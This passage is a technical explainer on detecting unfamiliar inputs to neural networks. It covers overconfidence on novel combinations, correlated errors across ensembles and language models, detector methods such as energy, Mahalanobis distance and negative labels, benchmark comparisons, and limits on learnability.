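| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adjusted noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

With ten classes, 10% confidence means that the classifier favours no answer. The penalty lowered confidence on noise to this level without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. It also helped with house numbers, which the classifier had never seen. The high confidence in the first column is therefore partly due to what the loss omits, and developers can change the loss.

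But the penalty did nothing for the 100 other classes of object. These images share edges, textures and backgrounds with the training images, and training on noise gave the network no reason to treat them differently. A new combination of familiar objects would probably resemble the training images even more closely. To lower confidence there, developers would need training images that resemble such combinations, so they would have to anticipate them. (Language models have a further problem, because many of their tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for abstaining.)

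### Models that are wrong together

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and check whether their predictions differ. A *deep ensemble* does this with copies of one network that start from different random parameters and train on the data in different orders. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that this method never compares a new input with the training inputs. It works only if the copies' predictions happen to differ on unfamiliar inputs. If the copies have all learned much the same solution, their predictions will agree even when that solution is wrong.

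In the earlier example of rain and worn tyres, models trained on the same data may or may not disagree about the combination they never saw. The extra stopping distance was a + b + c·a·b, and the training data could not determine *c* because the two conditions never occurred together. When a = b = 8 and the true *c* is 0.5, the extra distance is 48 metres. If three models keep their random starting values for *c* of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, they predict 9.6, 28.8 and 48 metres, and the spread is a clear warning. If the training procedure favours small parameters, *c* goes to zero in all three models and each predicts 16 metres. They then agree because they share a training procedure and a gap in their data.

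Researchers can also deliberately introduce disagreement between models. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) makes random changes to one layer of a trained network, then adjusts the next layer to cancel their effect on familiar data. The resulting copies agree on familiar inputs but can differ elsewhere, and their disagreement helped to identify unfamiliar images. They may still agree on a particular new combination, because the correction may work there too.

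Ordinary ensembles improve confidence estimates but don't make them reliable. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was 95.2% accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. On severely corrupted versions of the images, accuracy fell to 57.5% and the gap grew to 20.6 points. The ensemble was still the best of the four methods compared.

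For two models, the chance of a shared error depends on how often each is wrong and how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

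p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model also accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

Rare combinations can create such a correlation by themselves. Suppose a combination makes up 1% of cases, and two models each get 90% of those cases wrong but only 4% of all others, with independent errors within each group. Both models are then wrong in about 1% of all cases, roughly four times as often as if their errors were independent overall, and the rare combination accounts for 84% of those joint failures. Agreement between the two models would therefore be nearly worthless as evidence in the rare cases, even though it would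 be good evidence in ordinary ones.

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error.

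Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

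Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers to classify each claim as true or false from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both classifiers labelled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates, so a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one.

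### When confidence falls instead

Other experiments seem to contradict the claim that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions.

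A trained network's layers respond strongly to the patterns in its training data and weakly to most others, so the features of an unfamiliar image shrink as they pass through the network. The output then depends mainly on the *biases*, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced roughly the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input.

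Even the results of Hein and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey photographs. Confidence fell as the images became less like digits, so among the unfamiliar images it was highest on the letters. But 49% is still far too high for a classifier that is always wrong on photographs.

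Both behaviours follow from one expression. With two answers, the gap between their scores is roughly

gap = s · g + b

where *g* is the gap that a typical familiar input produces through its features, *s* is the strength of the features relative to that input, and *b* is the constant effect of the biases. Stretching an input makes *s* larger, and confidence rises towards 100%. Blurring an image or replacing it with an unrelated one usually makes *s* smaller, and the prediction drifts towards the constant. If the network doesn't represent what has changed, *s* stays at 1 and the confidence doesn't move.

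The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this account. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger features than normal images and moved the classifier's predictions away from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the images. But when they added specks of noise, its features grew stronger and it predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So even a very strange input can strongly activate a familiar feature.

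The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The only text dataset contained product reviews, and to make the shift larger, the researchers tested only unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident on their errors anyway, so this selection could produce some of the drift.

Drifting towards a constant is cautious only if the constant is cautious. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each class. But suppose a car's training data contain 999 scenes without a hazard for every scene with one. The constant answer is then "no hazard" with 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to *b* = 6.9 in favour of "no hazard". If a clearly visible hazard produces a push of 10 in the other direction, fog that weakens its features has this effect:

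| Strength of the features, *s* | Push towards "hazard" | Push towards "no hazard" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 | Hazard, 96% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.9 | No hazard, 87% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.9 | No hazard, 99.7% |

The model passes through a short range of low confidence and then becomes confident in the wrong answer. Rarer hazards make this worse by making the constant more extreme.

Developers can choose a training task in which the best constant output, the one a model should give if it ignores its input, is a safer one. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant output is to abstain. As images became less familiar, this model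 abstained more often, while a standard classifier almost never did.

### What a new combination does to confidence

Drift is unreliable for novel combinations of familiar parts. Each part can activate its usual features at full strength, so the features need not shrink. The pixel values are also within their normal range, so the combination is not far away in the sense of the ReLU theorem. The model's confidence depends on how the parts' contributions to the scores combine.

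When the parts support different answers, confidence tends to fall. Pearce and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs often activate known features in unusual patterns, and that these patterns lower confidence in a network with evenly spaced classes. In the crossroads example, the model gave "treat as an all-way stop" a probability of 93.6% for dark lights alone and 72% when the officer's raised palm was added. The answer was still wrong, but a rule requiring 90% confidence would have caught it.

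Adding another familiar condition can remove that warning. Suppose the power cut has also darkened the shop windows, and that in training, dark windows often appeared at junctions where an all-way stop was correct. If the dark windows add 2 to the score for that answer, the scores for "treat as an all-way stop", "wait" and "go" change from 4, 3 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0. The model's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 72% to 95%, even though the windows provide no information about what the officer wants and make the scene even rarer.

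Other models trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake, because they would have learned the same associations with dark lights and dark windows. The images contain no example of an officer overriding both.

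## Which signals can flag an unfamiliar input, and how are they computed?

A classifier's confidence can stay high on an input unlike anything in its training data, so researchers look for other quantities that change when an input is unfamiliar. An OOD detector turns one of these quantities into a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can add most detectors to a trained model without retraining it. Some detectors use only numbers the model has already computed, while others need the training data, extra models or a list of words.

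### Two measures of a detector

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones without fixing a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs have unusualness scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones have scores of 3 and 5, then five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more ordinary than familiar ones.

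A working system needs a threshold. To calculate *FPR@95*, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts. This fixes false alarms at 5% of familiar inputs, and a detector that flagged inputs at random would score 95%. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) uses this definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives instead. Its FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so figures under the two definitions aren't comparable.

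The choice of 95% also affects the measured error rate. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial photographs, one detector's average error rate on objects similar to the familiar ones was 36% at the 95% setting and 55% at the 99% setting. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are when the detector is in use.

### Signals in the output scores

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel call this signal the *maximum softmax probability*. It needs no extra computation at run time because the model already produces it. It can work even when the confidence is badly calibrated, since detection depends only on how inputs rank by confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

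Low confidence can also flag wrong answers on familiar inputs. In the same experiments, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 93%.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, kept the level by using the highest logit as the signal. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a closely related signal, the *energy*:

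E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The table compares three sets of logits:

| Logits | Confidence | Highest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 97.6% | 5 | −5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 97.6% | 2 | −2.02 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 49.8% | 5 | −5.70 |

The first two inputs have the same confidence, but their energies differ by 3, so a threshold of −4 would flag only the second. The third input strongly matches two classes, so a confidence threshold would flag it, even though it is the most familiar of the three by energy. This may be one reason why the highest logit did better than confidence with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Given a photograph of a familiar dog, a model can split its probability between two similar breeds.

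Liu and colleagues give a real example of the first pattern. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was almost 100% confident about a CIFAR-10 test image and 99% confident about an image of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%.

They argue that training lowers the energy of the training inputs, so low energy should indicate familiar data. But the usual loss depends only on differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit lowers the energy by 3 without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't directly control the energy. Energy may work mainly because unfamiliar images often produce weaker features, as Kang and colleagues found, and weaker features lead to lower logits. Novel combinations don't necessarily produce weaker features. At the crossroads, adding the officer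 to the dark lights changed the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 3, 0), which lowered the energy from −4.07 to −4.33 and made the rarer scene look more familiar.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) focuses more on how the logits are distributed across classes. In its tests, familiar and unfamiliar inputs often had similar average logits, but the unfamiliar ones had a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. Its detector uses the average gap between the highest logit and the rest. That gap is 4.5 for both of the first two rows in the table, so this detector cannot distinguish them either.

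### Distance from the training examples

A detector can also compare an input with the training data. For example, suppose rainfall and road wetness are each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) means heavy rain on a very wet road, and (2, −2) means heavy rain on a very dry one. Both values in each point are two standard deviations from average, so separate checks on rain and wetness give the same result for both points.

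The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation ρ into account. For two variables rescaled in this way, its square is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

which gives

(2, 2): (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4

(2, −2): (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80

If the measurements follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, about 12% of points lie at least as far out as the first point, but only about four in a billion billion lie as far out as the second. Separate limits on each variable, if symmetrical around the average, cannot flag the second point without also flagging the first, so a monitor has to check the variables jointly.

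In a classifier, the variables are the features that the network computes just before its final layer, often a thousand or more. Müller and Hein set out the standard method, which dates from 2018:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features h of each one.
2. Average the features within each class c to get its centre μ_c.
3. Estimate one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary together around the centres.
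4. For a new input, calculate (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value.

The detector needs the training data only once. Afterwards it stores the centres and the matrix, and each new input requires a few matrix multiplications.

The method assumes that each class forms a cloud of the same bell-like shape. Müller and Hein found that the features of many networks don't fit this assumption, because the size of the feature list varies widely between images. Inputs with small features tended to get small distances, whether they were familiar or not, so the detector often accepted black or single-colour images. Dividing each feature list by its length before step 2 largely removed the problem. For SwinV2-B, an image network, this reduced FPR@95 from 58% to 31% on NINCO, a set of photographs hand-checked for objects from the familiar classes. The change didn't help networks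 whose features already fitted the assumption.

*Nearest-neighbour* detectors make no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the score as the distance from the input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example. A driving dataset might form two clusters on some feature, with snow at −5 and beaches at +5. Their centre is at 0, so a snowy beach at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero from that centre, but a nearest-neighbour detector would flag the input because no training example is nearby. However, storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, and Zhang and colleagues found that searching them can make the detector far slower than one based on output scores.

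A third kind of distance uses the *residual*, the part of an input's features that the main directions of variation in the training data can't reproduce. In the rain example, the main direction runs through (1, 1). The point (2, 2) lies along that direction and has no residual, while (2, −2) is perpendicular to it, so the whole vector is residual. A detector called ViM converts the size of the residual into an extra logit and compares it with the logits of the known classes.

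*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combines features from early and late layers of the network, then multiplies a Mahalanobis distance by the squared residual. In their tests, the distance worked better for everyday photographs and the residual worked better for medical images. The calculation added less than 1% to running time when the network processed at least 16 images at once.

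### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble can separate two situations that look identical in a single probability. If two models both give 50% to "stop" and 50% to "go", they agree that the input is ambiguous. If one gives 99% to "stop" and the other gives 99% to "go", their average is also 50%, but the models have learned different rules. A common measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

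where H is the *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. The average entropy is also 0.69 in the first case, which leaves no disagreement, but only 0.06 in the second, which leaves 0.64. The disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. For numerical predictions such as temperature, the spread of the members does the same job.

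An ensemble needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. The signal also disappears when the members make the same mistake.

### Probability under a generative model

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs and can assign each new input a probability density, p(x). The obvious detector flags inputs with low log p(x). It needs no class labels, but it requires training a second model and running it on every input.

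The main difficulty with flagging inputs by their low density is that the input with the highest density can be one that almost never occurs. In a model of images with 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey in a standard bell curve, the uniform grey image has the highest density. But the model would practically never generate it, because the squared distances of the pixels from grey nearly always add up to between 850 and 1,150, and in the grey image they add up to 0. A detector that looked only for low density would still accept the grey image.

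A *typicality test* flags inputs whose log-density is far from the usual value in either direction, so it would reject the grey image. A *likelihood ratio* instead compares the model with a second one, p₀, trained on a broader range of images:

score = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Suppose a picture of empty sky has a log-density of −1,000 under a driving model and −900 under a general one, while a street scene has −3,000 and −3,400. The driving model alone ranks the sky as more familiar because smooth images are easy to predict. Subtracting the general model's log-density from the driving model's gives the log of the density ratio, which is −100 for the sky and +400 for the street, so the street now ranks as more familiar.

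Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for OOD detection. Densities and likelihood ratios are more useful when computed on a classifier's features. A Mahalanobis distance is, up to a constant, the negative log-density under a bell-shaped (Gaussian) model. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the centre of all the training data, which makes it a likelihood ratio between two such models.

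### Training on example outliers

Developers who can retrain a model can show it examples of what to reject. *Outlier exposure*, from 2018, penalises confidence on a collection of outliers, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. Liu and colleagues instead trained the energy directly, with this penalty:

max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

With m_in at −10 and m_out at −5, a familiar image with an energy of −8 adds 4 to the loss, and so does an outlier with an energy of −7. Familiar images below −10 and outliers above −5 add nothing. Retraining with this loss reduced the average FPR@95 on the six CIFAR-10 tests from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure.

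Outlier exposure adds no computation at run time, but how well it works depends on which outliers the developers choose. In the OpenOOD tests, Zhang and colleagues found that outliers helped mainly when they resembled the unfamiliar images in the test. With CIFAR-100, a collection of 100 classes, outlier exposure had the best AUROC on similar unfamiliar images, at 88%, but on very different ones it scored 81% and fell behind several methods that used no outliers. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the kangaroo as an example of an object missing from urban driving data. Training on pictures of deer and cows would probably help a detector flag a kangaroo more than training on pictures of wallpaper would.

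### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and phrases into lists of numbers that developers can compare directly. The similarity between an image x and a phrase t is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and detectors exaggerate the differences by computing a(x, t) = exp(cosine / 0.01). The simplest method applies softmax to the names of the familiar classes and flags images with low confidence. *Negative-label* methods add names that should not apply:

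score = Σ a(x, familiar names) / [Σ a(x, familiar names) + Σ a(x, negative names)]

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the photograph's cosine were 0.28 with "electric ray" and 0.24 with the next-closest class, the model would be 98% confident in the ray when choosing between those two names. If the negative list contained "Denison barb" with a cosine of 0.31, the familiar names' share would fall to 5% and the detector would flag the image. The model converts the names to numbers once in advance, so even 25,000 of them add little computation per image.

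Detection depends heavily on which names are on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on images like this one. Average FPR@95 was 78% with the best detector that used only familiar names, and 75% with negative names chosen from WordNet, a lexical database, to be far from every familiar class. It fell to 59% when a language model wrote the names of 20 close relatives of each familiar class, and to 14% when the list contained the correct names of the test objects. The models could therefore distinguish most of the objects when given the correct names.

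The language model's advantage may be slightly inflated, because the people who named the test objects had also seen descriptions from a GPT model. Dictionaries don't list rare compound events, such as an officer directing traffic under unlit traffic lights, so someone or something has to compose a phrase for each event first.

### Evidence that builds up over a stream

Detectors that judge each input separately produce false alarms at a steady rate. At a 5% false alarm rate and 30 camera frames a second, a car's detector would flag 1.5 ordinary frames a second on average. A stream test instead looks for a change across a sequence of inputs, so many slightly unusual inputs can add up to strong evidence.

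Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, describes a version called a *conformal martingale*:

1. For each input so far, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others.
2. Rank the newest input by this distance, from 0 for the most ordinary to 1 for the most unusual. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and bet on the next rank, at odds that leave the capital unchanged on average if all ranks are equally likely.
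4. Raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches 1/α.

The probability of a false alarm over the whole stream is then at most α. For example, a bet could multiply the capital by 1.5 when the rank is in the upper half and by 0.5 when it is in the lower half. If a change in the weather puts 80% of ranks in the upper half, the capital grows by about 20% per input and reaches 100, the threshold for α = 1%, after about 25 inputs. If only 60% of ranks are in the upper half, the capital shrinks under this bet. A more cautious bet, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, would reach 100 after about 230 inputs.

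Majumdar applied the test to images of a robot's workspace. Partway through, the table changed colour, and the capital then rose sharply. He used the test for a different purpose, to train features that ignore such changes.

The guarantee assumes that, without a change, the inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption because each one resembles the last. The comparison set also grows to include the new inputs, so a lasting change gradually becomes familiar. A single strange scene among ordinary ones provides too little evidence to trigger the alarm.

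### Which detectors lead?

Müller and Hein compared detectors on 44 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows the FPR@95 averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images from OpenOOD, where lower is better. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while SwinV2-B and EVA02-L were first trained on larger collections.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | EVA02-L | Average of 44 networks |
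|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72% | 43% | 27% | 53% |
| Highest logit | 76% | 35% | 24% | 49% |
| Energy | 96% | 36% | 23% | 53% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68% | 40% | 26% | 49% |
| ViM | 53% | 36% | 18% | 42% |
| Mahalanobis | 50% | 42% | 20% | 43% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 52% | 27% | 18% | 35% |

Detectors based on features perform best, and the best overall is the Mahalanobis distance with normalised features. But the choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. Plain confidence on EVA02-L missed fewer unfamiliar images than any of these detectors did on ResNet-50.

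A detector that works on one network can also fail on another. Energy was no better than guessing on this ResNet-50, although Zhang and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 89% for it on another ResNet-50 with clearly different images. Their best detector for ImageNet in 2023 was ASH, which sets most of a network's features to zero before calculating the energy. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH's average AUROC was only 45% on Swin-T, which has a different design.

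OpenOOD divides unfamiliar images into *near-OOD*, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and *far-OOD*, which are easier. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L with these and other sets. The table shows the best result for each set:

| Unfamiliar images | Group in OpenOOD | FPR@95 | AUROC | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1% | 99.8% | ViM |
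| OpenImage-O (mixed objects) | Far | 6% | 98.8% | Mahalanobis, normalised |
| Textures | Far | 21% | 94.1% | Mahalanobis, normalised |
| NINCO (mixed objects) | Near | 17% | 96.7% | Mahalanobis, normalised |
| SSB-hard (mixed objects) | Near | 33% | 92.7% | ViM |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (mislabelled images) | Not included | 65% | 84.2% | Mahalanobis, normalised (relative version for AUROC) |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best detector for each set, which nobody could choose before seeing the results. The near/far division is also less meaningful than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them, making near-OOD harder by definition. EVA02-L now does better on NINCO than on Textures, although some Textures images contain familiar objects, which makes that set look harder than it is.

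For the last row, Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 of ImageNet's own test images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Other benchmarks take unfamiliar images from different sources, so a detector can pick up on differences in style. These images came from the same source as the familiar ones, and the original labellers had mistaken each object for a familiar class, which makes them harder than a random selection of new objects would be. The best of the eight conventional classifiers, DINOv3-7B, accepted 64% of the images as familiar. SigLIP2, a vision-language model, accepted 51% when given negative names from a language model.

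Pre-training also makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar. The classes in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that EVA02-L trained on before it learned the final 1,000 classes, so the network had probably seen correctly labelled examples of those objects. Its result therefore shows that it can detect objects outside its current list of classes, which is easier than detecting objects it has never encountered.

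Feature-based detectors have a larger lead on images other than everyday photographs. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 detectors on everyday, medical and industrial images. Energy had an average AUROC of 70% on everyday images, 55% on medical images and 67% on industrial images, while the normalised Mahalanobis distance had 87%, 84% and 96%. On videos of surgery, energy scored 33%, so it usually ranked the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Krumpl and colleagues' own detector had the best overall average, at 94%.

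No detector works best in every case, so developers need a way to choose one before they know what unfamiliar inputs will look like. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) predict a shortlist of detectors from eight measurements of a network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its centre. They fitted the method on one network design and tested it on another. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because a developer without unfamiliar examples would still have to guess which detector on it was best.

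## How far can these detectors be trusted on rare combinations?

These detectors can't be trusted very far on their own. A detector can do well on standard benchmarks and still miss a new combination of familiar things. Even one that caught 95% of rare events could raise thousands of false alarms for each event it caught.

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal detector would need to know. Let p(x) be the probability density of an input x among familiar data, q(x) its density among unfamiliar data, and π the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. Then

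P(unfamiliar | x) = π · q(x) / [π · q(x) + (1 − π) · p(x)]

Training data provide information only about the distribution they were drawn from. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors therefore measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether a network's features are unusual, and output-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known label applies. An input can come from a different distribution without producing unusual features or making the network unsure.

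Familiar data, however plentiful, can't show whether unfamiliar values tend to be higher or lower. For example, a measurement might follow a bell curve centred on 0 in familiar data and on 2 in unfamiliar data, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector built from the exact familiar curve alone will flag values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A detector that also used the fact that unfamiliar values tend to be higher would flag only high values and reach 92%.

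### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The features that distinguish cats from vehicles don't distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

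To separate the faults of the features from those of the detectors, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet's classes from similar new ones. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

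Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions of variation that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

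Output-based detectors also have trouble distinguishing combinations of familiar objects from new classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, and networks are less certain about these photographs even though the objects are familiar. Output-based detectors separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Low confidence may therefore mean only that a scene contains two familiar objects.

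Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a detector using plain confidence wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR@95). Detectors using the highest logit, entropy or energy also averaged over 60%. These averages leave out feature-based detectors, the best of which averaged 35% in Müller and Hein's comparison on other images.

A similar test on text gave even higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. The test used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, a source absent from its training. But those pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so accepting one does harm only if BART then misclassifies it.

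### Do the usual remedies help?

Training on example outliers improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or foggy images. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outliers, and the second was over 10% less accurate on such images. It had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of unusual images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly. This makes the method poorly suited to novel combinations, most of which still have a correct answer among the model's outputs.

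Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the unknown inputs the network later receives. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "anything else" examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network could then identify bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

Epistemic uncertainty raises a different problem, because it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, a model's parameters would be fully determined and its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues saw the start of this in a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a model with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

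The argument is weaker for some novel combinations because it assumes that enough data will determine every parameter that matters. In the example of rain and worn tyres, examples with only one condition couldn't be used to estimate *c*, the strength of their joint effect. A method that tracked every value of *c* consistent with the data would stay uncertain about the combination however many of these examples it received, but an ordinary ensemble might not.

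Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and broader pre-training do help. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, the FPR@95 of plain confidence fell from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested. Using the highest logit instead reduced the DINOv2 figure to 45%. Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unfamiliar images better. But some of the largest gains came from models whose pre-training data included ImageNet-21k, the source of the supposedly new classes.

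Even with the largest model, the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) was over 5%. Actual detectors did considerably worse than the oracle, so both the detectors and the features could be improved.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether any training procedure could guarantee good detection from familiar data alone. They considered families of situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. They call detection *learnable* for a family if a single procedure gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results from error rates to AUROC.

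Detection isn't learnable if the family includes every possible pair of distributions, because both distributions in a pair can produce the same input. The crossroads scene, for example, occurs in about one in five million images of ordinary driving but might make up a large share of the images on a stormy night. Accepting it is correct only if it came from ordinary driving. The better choice depends on π and q, which the training data don't contain.

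Even when the pairs don't overlap, standard neural networks can't learn detection across all of them unless the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is far too large for this to help in practice.

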